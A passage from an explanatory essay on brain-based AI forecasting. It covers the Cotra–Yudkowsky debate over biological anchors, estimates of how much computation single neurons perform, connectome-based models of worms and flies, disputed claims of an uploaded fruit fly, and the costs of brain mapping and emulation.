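Cotra allowed for steadily better methods, but Yudkowsky objects that new methods do more than reduce the computing that old ones need. Cotra's rate of improvement implies that AI methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing should have been able to match any AI of 2021. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because deep neural networks barely worked in 2006 and more computing would not have fixed them. The winning entry in a 2007 film-recommendation contest combined 107 separate models, because its makers had no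 standard way to get better results from one much larger model.

Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that perhaps each method improves with more computing up to some point, after which it gains little, and a new method raises that point. Overall progress can then look smooth if researchers keep finding new methods in time. Vanessa Kosoy replied that this undermines Cotra's main anchors, which assume that 2020 methods would keep working in a network the size of a brain. If they stopped improving before reaching that size, the methods that replaced them might need a completely different amount of computing.

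Yudkowsky suspected that the design of OpenAI's GPT language models would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. This is a problem for his claim about late dates. If Cotra's route would work, her forecast is a rough upper limit, because more efficient methods can only bring the date forward. Otherwise, the real requirement could be higher than hers. An imaginary Open Philanthropy makes this objection in the dialogue, and Yudkowsky grants that it has some justice. He then separates his two conclusions, saying that we can learn very little from the biological estimate and that his own view of AI happens to give earlier dates. The second conclusion therefore rests on his judgement of how quickly researchers will find better methods, which he admits is hard to predict.

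He also finds it suspicious that Cotra's median forecast was about 30 years away, because the writer Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that AI is always forecast to be 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years and that some people who had used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less, so the method evidently does not always lead to 30. Even if it did, the match with Platt's joke would not show which of Cotra's assumptions was wrong.

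### What Karnofsky and Shulman defend

Karnofsky's complaint that Yudkowsky attacks assumptions Cotra never made depends on how Cotra interpreted her dates. She expected that once the route she priced became affordable, somebody would succeed either that way or more cheaply. This makes her dates too late in one respect, but she still treated them as central estimates, partly because other things, such as the time it takes to test a system, could cause delays. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of success within the next few years and underestimate the chance by dates such as 2075, when somebody would probably have found a different route.

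This answers the charge that Cotra ignored better methods, but it still depends on the expensive route working. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender, while Yudkowsky thought it would probably stall. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says Cotra's report "nailed the scaling hypothesis", the idea that AI keeps improving as developers use more computing power.

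Shulman's defence was that computing has grown far more than the number of researchers. Kosoy raised a different objection, that even a constant number of researchers produces a growing stock of knowledge, so ideas can grow quickly while the number of researchers grows slowly. Shulman replied that other evidence can separate the effect of hardware from that of ideas, including experiments that run old and new programs on old and new computers. He said these tend to show that both contribute to progress, but hardware contributes more.

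If Shulman is right, a forecaster who ignores computing ignores the biggest measurable cause of progress. But Yudkowsky's objection is about how much computing is enough for human-level AI, which a trend in computing cannot show.

### Lin's objection to the upper limit

Karnofsky's use of the method as a bound depends partly on the evolution anchor. If developers could afford as much computing as all nervous systems have ever done, they should be able to find an intelligent design by trial and error. In April 2022, Jennifer Lin questioned this in *A review of the bio anchors report*.

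Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe Lin's view that to rerun evolution, programmers would have to simulate a complex world, give the simulated brains some kind of body, and define the set of brain designs to search. Lin thinks simulating the world is technically possible, though it could add a lot to the cost. The set of designs is a deeper problem, because nobody knows how to specify it. Brains have a complicated mixture of forward and feedback connections, and their structure changes during life, whereas programmers usually fixed the structure of a 2020 neural network before training it. If the set is too narrow, it might not contain a design for an intelligent brain, and if it is too broad, a search might never find one, even with as much computing as evolution used.

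Ahuja and Schmidt also collected attempts to put numbers on what Cotra's evolution anchor leaves out.

| What the estimate includes | Computing needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| The same, plus a world as detailed as an atmospheric simulation | 10^41, since the world adds only about 4 × 10^29 |
| The Earth's whole energy budget, converted into computing | 10^45 |
| All nervous systems, with an allowance for luck | Up to 10^47 |
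| Every molecule of living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

The allowance for luck is there because intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved in their past, however unlikely that was, and a typical planet might need many more attempts. Ahuja and Schmidt's upper limit, 2 × 10^40 FLOP, is slightly lower than Cotra's figure. They converted the Earth's energy into computing at the human body's efficiency, which they expect to be higher than the average organism's.

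These estimates differ by nearly 20 powers of ten, but none addresses Lin's objection, because they cover only how much computation a search would take, not which designs it would include. Developers, unlike evolution, can borrow ideas from the brain and abandon poor designs early, so they may never need such a search. Lin's objection therefore shows that Cotra's largest figure is not a guaranteed upper limit, but it doesn't show that AI will arrive late.

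How much this matters depends on how likely brains are to use a design that such a search could not reach. A commenter on *A review of the bio anchors report* put the probability at about 50% for Lin and 10% for Cotra, considered even 5% generous, and attributed the disagreement to different starting intuitions. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Raising that to 50%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, would cut her chance of transformative AI by 2100 from almost 80% to about 44%.

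## How much computation a single neuron performs

Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power is about a million times higher than Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, mostly because the two model neurons differently. Low estimates are based on a point neuron, which adds up its arriving spikes, at about one FLOP each, and fires when the total passes a threshold. If real neurons do much more with their inputs, a machine that copies them will need more computing power than the low estimates.

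### What dendrites could add

Dendrites can produce their own spikes, so inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the whole cell. In one set of recordings from living animals, cited by Carlsmith, dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did. Spikes use a lot of energy, which suggests that the dendritic spikes are useful for something.

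Dendrites may still take little computation to model. Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's investigation, argued that a dendrite's tree shape limits how many complicated operations it can perform. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOPs to add them up and perhaps 10 more to decide whether to fire. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own threshold, the total rises only from 1,010 FLOPs to 1,120. Even with as many thresholds as inputs, the total would be only about 11 times the original.

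However, this example processes every input at every step, whereas low estimates of the brain's computing count only the spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOPs each, would take 1,000 FLOPs. The amount of computation that dendrites add therefore depends heavily on how often a model has to update them. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a model could collect inputs over many steps and then calculate all the neuron's spikes for that period at once.

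### Copying a neuron with a deep network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate it. They used a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron with many branches, from the rat cortex. They sent random patterns of spikes to the model's synapses and recorded its voltage and the spikes it fired. Then they trained the networks to predict both from the same inputs, one millisecond at a time.

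The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 units. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Small differences matter because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, a model that wrongly predicts a spike in 1% of the silent milliseconds will produce ten false spikes for every real one.

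Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses that let in more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so neighbouring inputs can strengthen each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the target, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it. They needed only one unit to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard type of point neuron. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary by the team's research centre in Jerusalem, says it takes around 600 to 900 artificial point neurons to match one cortical neuron. The summary does not settle how much of this capacity the brain uses.

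Carlsmith calculated what the seven-layer network costs to run. Each unit combines 35 milliseconds of activity from everything in the layer below, so every millisecond requires:

- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 units = 5.7 million multiplications
- other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiplications

Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total, rounded up, is 2 × 10^7 FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. With 10^11 neurons, the whole brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about the same as Dettmers's estimate and 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

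This estimate counts the computation used by one particular network that imitates a detailed simulation of a neuron. The simulation itself needs perhaps a thousand times more, which would put the brain at about 10^24 FLOP/s. Both models describe the same cell, so neither figure can be the amount of computing that the cell's work requires. Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound and released their data so that others could look for smaller networks.

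The neuron also may not be able to do everything the network can. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work, even though predicting one may take a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

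### A cheaper copy of the same neuron

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell with a model designed to work more like a neuron. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it has to process recent inputs again every millisecond. A real neuron keeps traces of its recent past in its voltage and chemistry. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron keeps such traces in about 20 memory units, which are numbers that fade at different rates. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these units using their current values and the new inputs. The model then calculates the chance of a spike from the updated units.

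The seven-layer network had about 10 million parameters. With 53,000 parameters, the ELM neuron passed an AUC of 0.991, which Beniaguev's team had considered good enough. A second version, which first sums the inputs on each branch, needed 8,104. After a little more trimming, 5,329 parameters were enough for an AUC above 0.9915.

In these models, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. The table uses that rate for the two ELM neurons and Carlsmith's figures for the other models, and it treats all 10^11 neurons as alike. The first three rows leave out the computation needed to add up arriving spikes.

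| Model of one neuron | FLOP per millisecond | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model (two equations) | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 16,000 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Basic ELM neuron | 106,000 | 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation | 10^10 (very rough) | 10^24 |

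Using a better model of the neuron therefore cuts the estimate about a thousandfold without losing accuracy. The estimate could fall further. In the smallest ELM neuron, 2,925 of the 5,329 parameters are synaptic weights, which a program would need only when a spike arrives. Applying the other 2,404 every millisecond would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Most of the brain's neurons are also much smaller than a layer 5 pyramidal cell. If only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex needed this much detail, they would take about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, just inside Carlsmith's range.

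A point neuron is still too simple a model. When Spieler and colleagues fitted an integrate-and-fire model to the same data, it scored only 0.9117. Accurate models needed at least 10 memory units and a hidden layer to combine the inputs. But inputs on the same branch could be added together, so one operation per spike through a synapse may be about right for the synapses themselves. The extra computation comes from what the neuron does with the totals.

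### Many simple units or fewer complex ones

A machine could use a larger number of simple units instead of copying neurons one by one. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested that trade-off by building networks of ELM neurons. They fixed the total number of parameters and varied how many neurons shared them. One task was to add two spoken digits, which the network received as spikes. The other was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text.

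On both tasks, the best networks had an intermediate number of neurons of intermediate complexity. The team's explanation is that very simple neurons give a poor signal, while large numbers of neurons start to duplicate each other's work. They found a similar optimum when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead of parameters. Quadrupling the number of parameters for the Wikipedia task changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Those neurons have about as much memory as the ones that imitate a cortical cell.

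This suggests that the complexity of cortical neurons could be an efficient use of resources, and that forecasters should not dismiss it as irrelevant biological detail. Simpler neurons might still do the same work in a larger network, since networks of them also improved as they grew. Results from two small tasks can't show how much larger the network would have to be to do everything a brain does.

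### Human neurons and rat neurons

Beniaguev's target was a rat neuron, and human neurons may be harder to copy. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks to imitate models of a human and a rat pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. The networks varied in depth but always had 128 units per layer. At every depth, they predicted the human cell's spikes less accurately than the rat cell's.

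Human cells have larger dendrites than rodent cells, and their NMDA currents respond more steeply to voltage. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, reports that total dendrite length in these layers averages 11.6 millimetres for human cells and 5.5 for rodent cells. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018) proposed another measure of complexity, the number of NMDA spikes that a cell's branches can produce at once without affecting each other. An NMDA spike is a local surge of voltage driven by NMDA receptors. In their models, a human cell could produce about 25 of these spikes and a rat cell about 14. Both counts are lower bounds, because branches that are active at different times can act more independently.

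If the computing needed grows in proportion to the dendrite's length or the number of independent branches, a human neuron needs about twice as much as a rat neuron. That difference is far smaller than the thousandfold reduction from switching imitators. The network comparison does not give a more exact ratio, because a lower score at the same depth does not show how much computing would close the gap. It also used the same kind of network as Beniaguev's experiment, so some of the difference may come from the imitator. Segev and London worked on both studies, so the evidence is not fully independent.

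Human neurons may also perform operations that rat neurons do not. Researchers who recorded from human tissue removed during surgery found dendritic spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to cause them, and smaller when the input was stronger. In a model based on these recordings, a dendrite responded to either of two inputs but not to both together. A point neuron cannot do this, because adding a second excitatory input can only push it closer to firing. A network of three simple units can, so the operation may still take little computation.

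### Simulated and living neurons

All of these networks imitate simulations of neurons. The human cell models draw on measurements of living tissue, but one neuroscientist told Carlsmith it was not obvious that such models capture everything a neuron does. If they leave out something important, reproducing a real neuron could take more computation. It could also take less, because the networks had to predict the exact timing of spikes, and in many parts of the brain only the average firing rate may matter.

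Simple models predict the spikes of living neurons fairly well in some experiments. In one review that Carlsmith cites, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells kept alive in a dish. But the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, so these results do little to test the dendrites' contribution, which is the disputed part.

A circuit with a known function provides a better test. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. Models without dendrites can reproduce these rhythms, and neurons with very different properties can produce almost the same ones, so keeping the rhythm doesn't require an exact copy of each cell. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, warned that most models still fail to switch smoothly between rhythms as the animal does. How much detail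 a model needs depends on what the neurons do, and researchers don't know what most neurons in the cortex do.

### Glia, chemical signals and learning

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain and states that including dendrites, slow chemical signals and glia raises the estimate by orders of magnitude, but gives no calculation for the increase. A process can be essential to thought and still take little computation to model, so each process's contribution needs its own argument.

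The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons. If each took as much computing as a neuron, the total would double. For the total to grow tenfold, the average glial cell would have to take nine times as much computing as a neuron, while using about 3% as much energy. The best candidates for needing that much are astrocytes, star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses. In zebrafish, they keep track of whether the animal's actions are failing and trigger a change in behaviour. One human astrocyte may be in contact with two million synapses, so astrocytes could require a lot of computing if each contact needed frequent updates. Their known signals take between about a tenth of a second and several seconds, which suggests that infrequent updates would be enough.

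Neurons also release neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect whole groups of cells. In part of the pituitary gland, a nerve ending fires about 400 times for each packet it releases. If every synapse in the brain released packets at this rate, modelling one release would have to take 400 times as much computing as modelling one spike through a synapse to double the total. It would take that much only if the neuropeptides had complicated effects that differed from cell to cell.

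Learning is the most likely of the three to raise the total. Learning by gradient descent only about doubles the computation needed to run an artificial network, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning for each spike through a synapse. But if synapses have to update some internal state every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one operation per update. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which are far more numerous than synapses. If the brain adjusts them separately, the estimate would rise further.

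### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful experiment would record the spikes arriving all over a living neuron's dendrites and the spikes it fires, while the animal does something that depends on that neuron. When Carlsmith investigated, no method could reliably do this. Shapira and colleagues expect progress from two newer techniques. Electron microscopes can now map the position and size of the synapses on whole human neurons, and fluorescent proteins that respond to voltage could show the strength of individual synapses in living tissue. Both would make the simulations more realistic, but neither would show which inputs a neuron receives in a working brain.

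With such recordings, researchers could fit every model in the table to the same cell. They would also need to know how much the cell's response varies when the inputs repeat, because a model is accurate enough if its errors are no larger than that variation. If an Izhikevich model met this standard for most types of neuron, about 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to simulate their firing. If only models like the ELM neuron met it, the figure would be nearer 10^18, or 10^17 if they worked just as well when updated every 10 milliseconds. An estimate of 10^21 would require neurons that no compact model can copy, and the only cell that seemed to be an example turned out to be one that a compact model can copy.

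## Whether a wiring diagram determines what a brain does

Anyone who emulates a brain must set the neuron model's parameters for every cell, whichever model proves accurate enough. Most plans for emulation assume that a scan of dead tissue can supply these parameters. They rely on the premise that a good enough connectome, labelled with each cell's type, determines what the brain will do. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Schons's late-2040s date for a human emulation depends on this premise. Nobody can test it on a person yet, but researchers have complete connectomes for a few small animals.

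### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after a decade of tracing cells with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images, as Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) recount in their review *Connectomes*. Forty years later, models based on the map can reproduce particular behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but no model yet faithfully emulates the whole worm.

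Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts its neural activity. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on under light and contain a protein that glows in response to calcium, which enters a neuron when it is excited. Every 30 seconds, they switched on one neuron in the worm's head and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or about 6%, switching on one neuron made the other respond reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

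Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, but many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that the map barely linked to them. Randi and colleagues also simulated the worm's network, setting the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and estimating from gene activity whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron. The simulation predicted how strongly each neuron would respond less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measured responses improved the predictions, but they were still poor.

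One reason is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it excited three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, some of them in less than a second.

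These results refute the simplest version of the premise, that the connections alone are enough. They are less of a problem for a map that includes detailed cell types. Most of the 53 pairs had a matching neuropeptide and receptor, so a scan that also recorded those molecules might have predicted the links. The experiment was limited because the worms were held still and the engineered strain moves much more slowly than normal worms. Some of the mismatch could also come from the simulation's assumptions about how neurons behave. Randi and colleagues add that drifting neuropeptides may suit a tiny animal particularly well, and might act more slowly or weakly in a large brain.

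### Predicting a fly's responses from its wiring

The fruit fly has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but its wiring has so far predicted its activity better. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 127,000 fly neurons, built from a connectome with 50 million synapses. The model used point neurons that differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited other cells. The researchers took nearly all the settings from earlier research and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse.

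Activating the model's sugar-tasting neurons activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the connection strengths randomly shuffled, the motor neuron became active in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the real wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies. The model predicted that switching on 11 of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, four also caused extension. So 95% of the predictions were correct, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. Finding 10 of the 14 types that caused extension is better evidence for the model than the overall percentage. Across all 164 predictions they tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without the 106 cell types. One of the correct predictions was that a group of taste neurons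 would suppress feeding, which was surprising because these neurons were thought to attract flies to food.

Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It also missed one that seems to rely on neuropeptides, as some of the worm's signals do. The model leaves out hunger and other internal states, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be right. They tested it on feeding and on cleaning the antennae, where fairly short chains of neurons link sensation to movement, so it may be less accurate for behaviour that depends on memory.

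In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons from the part of the visual system that detects motion, allowing the 64 types of neuron to differ in their properties. The connectome supplied the wiring but left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. The team used machine learning to find values that let the network detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of real neurons.

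They trained 50 such models and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or to dark. They also identified the fly's well-known motion-detecting cells. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted light and dark responses well, but poorly predicted which direction of motion a cell responds to most strongly. Training without detailed wiring did not work well either.

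Models with the same wiring and training still made different predictions about one cell type, which responds to upward motion in real flies. Some models predicted this, some predicted downward motion, and others predicted no preference. The "upward" models were the best at detecting motion, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 for the "downward" ones. A measurement from the real cell shows which prediction is correct, and choosing the models that match it also gives the right answer for two other cell types.

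This method requires researchers to know what a circuit is for, which is easy for motion detection. For most of the human cortex, nobody could specify the task precisely enough to train a model on it. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted emulation to work without that kind of understanding.

Some predictions from wiring came before the measurements. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly connectome to argue that six little-known cell types help the fly see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the predicted function of three of them. They still call connectomes necessary but not sufficient, partly because the number of synapses between two neurons does not directly give the connection's strength.

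### How many neurons researchers would have to record

If the wiring allows several patterns of activity, recordings can rule some out. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many recordings this takes. They simulated one network to stand in for a real brain and a second with the same wiring but different neuron properties, such as how easily each neuron becomes active. They then adjusted the second network's neuron properties until it matched the activity of a few "recorded" neurons in the first, and checked whether it also matched the rest.

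*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* concludes that a connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, but that also recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Recordings alone, without the connectome, did not predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons at all. Its theory can also identify which neurons are most useful to record.

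The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the number of neurons. If 100,000 neurons only produce mixtures of five patterns, a small sample of them can reveal which mixture is present. A circuit that only tracks which way a fly is facing needs very few patterns.

This is encouraging for human emulation because it suggests that researchers might not need to record all 86 billion neurons. However, nobody knows the dimensionality of everything a human brain can do, and it could be very high. The theory also assumes that the wiring is correct and that the model neurons follow the right equations. In the worm, neuropeptides carry signals outside the wiring. *Partial Observation Can Induce Mechanistic Mismatches in Data-Constrained RNNs* (Qian et al., 2024) shows that a model fitted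 to recordings of only some neurons can work by a different mechanism from the original.

### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It had connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body, and it released a video of the result. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". This seems to be the 91% from Shiu's paper, which is the share of its predictions about particular neurons that were correct. That figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

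The connectome that Eon used covers the brain but not the rest of the nervous system. Andregg conceded in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Eon instead used existing knowledge of what the brain does when a fly wants to move in a certain way, and connected that activity to the simulated body. The team therefore designed the link from brain to legs rather than copying it from the fly's wiring. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the project as "very much a work-in-progress".

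Some of the critics want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for clear definitions and agreed tests of success. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026), asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the activity that tracks a fly's heading. Shiu's model also gives every neuron the same properties, so it arguably falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which requires diverse cell types.

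Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic video can prove little. They connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, sending signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons in random combinations. They then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one, even though a worm's nervous system has no legs to control. Only the added network learned, and Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well as the connectome. Shiu's shuffling test is much better evidence that wiring matters, but it tested the feeding circuit, not how Eon's fly moves.

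A newer connectome removes one of Eon's obstacles. It maps over 166,000 neurons in a male fly and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Enthusiasts soon used versions of it to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track of the rhythm game and could not play others. Some projects had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as the worm–fly experiment did. Mineault thinks the nerve cord could make a big difference to simulations, but says nobody has uploaded a fly.

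### Recording, mapping and simulating larger brains

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly announcement, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse has 70 million neurons, about 550 times as many as Shiu's model. The best mouse dataset, described in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, combines wiring and activity for nearly 12,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about one in 6,000 of the mouse's total. Artificial networks based on this wiring did better on decision-making tasks than networks without it. That suggests the wiring is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can reproduce what a mouse's brain does.

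Recording methods have improved considerably since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The table gives Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for how many neurons each method can record at once.

| Method | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand |
| Calcium imaging | A few thousand | About a million in mouse cortex; nearly all in a larval zebrafish |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds | Tens of thousands |

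Calcium signals are too slow to show every spike. Voltage imaging can distinguish individual spikes, but it covers far fewer cells. Nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, measured by both the number of neurons and the speed of recording, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that rate, recording every human neuron 200 times a second would become possible in about 50 years. The slower growth rate given on their report's website implies 85 years. Both figures assume steady growth, but new funding could change the pace because the field is small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation.

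The estimated cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, mainly because microscopes became faster and software took over much of the tracing. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone would cost $1,000 per rodent neuron. At that rate, proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $70 billion.

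The fall from $16,500 to $100 took about 40 years, so the cost halved every five or six years on average. At that rate, getting from $1,000 to the one cent per neuron that Schons wants for a human map would take about 90 years. The average probably understates the current pace, because automatic tracing is fairly recent. But Schons's date still depends on mapping costs falling far faster than they have so far.

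A cheaper map could still lack the chemical details that a model needs, most of which electron microscopes miss. Expansion microscopy may help. Technicians swell the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and they can label particular proteins at the same time. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved problem.

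Simulating a mammal's brain also takes memory and communication between chips, in addition to fast arithmetic. With the simplest model neurons, a human brain needs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the peak speed of ten V100 chips. But storing the strengths of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at four bytes each takes 400 to 4,000 trillion bytes. A V100 holds at most 32 billion, so the synapses alone would fill between 12,500 and 125,000 chips. Each spike also has to reach thousands of synapses, many of them on other chips. A forecast that compares only FLOP/s will therefore predict too early a date.

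### Markram's ten-year forecast

In a 2009 TED talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his team could build a simulated human brain in ten years, a period that has now passed. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building very detailed simulations of rat neurons. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme based largely on his vision.

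Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost control of it in 2015. That year the Blue Brain team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and shared computing tools, but no working simulation of a human brain.

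Markram's computers were far too slow for the model he had in mind. The 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a human brain at that level of detail would need 10^22 FLOP/s, about 25,000 times the speed of the Fugaku supercomputer in 2020. He also lacked a connectome, so his team inferred the rat's connections largely from statistical rules about where the branches of neurons come close together. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an accurate connectome would be enough. But it shows that a leading, well-funded expert can be badly wrong about the date, and that simulating more neurons doesn't make up for missing data about them.

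### What neuroscientists expect a preserved brain to reveal

A copy of a person must behave like a human and also have that person's memories. In a 2025 survey, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists whether the brain's structure stores memories. Most said it does, mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, but they did not agree on which physical features matter most. Their median estimate of the chance that anyone could extract long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure was about 40%. They gave about the same median estimate that a preserved brain could contain enough information to build a successful emulation.

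The two results are compatible, because someone can believe that synaptic strengths store memories and still doubt that a scan of dead tissue would show them accurately enough. The 40% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. But a forecaster who accepts the figure and gives a date for emulation from a preserved brain should also give a large chance that the method never works.

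The median participant expected a successful emulation of *C. elegans* in about 2045 and of a mouse in about 2065, compared with 2125 for a human. The date for the worm is only a few years before Schons's date for the first human brain model.

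## How brain-based AI forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of brain emulation give dates that are still decades away. Brain-based AI forecasts are easier to check because they included predictions about hardware, spending and software for years that have now passed. Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, but many forecasters now expect it long before Cotra's median of 2052.

### The early dates for hardware

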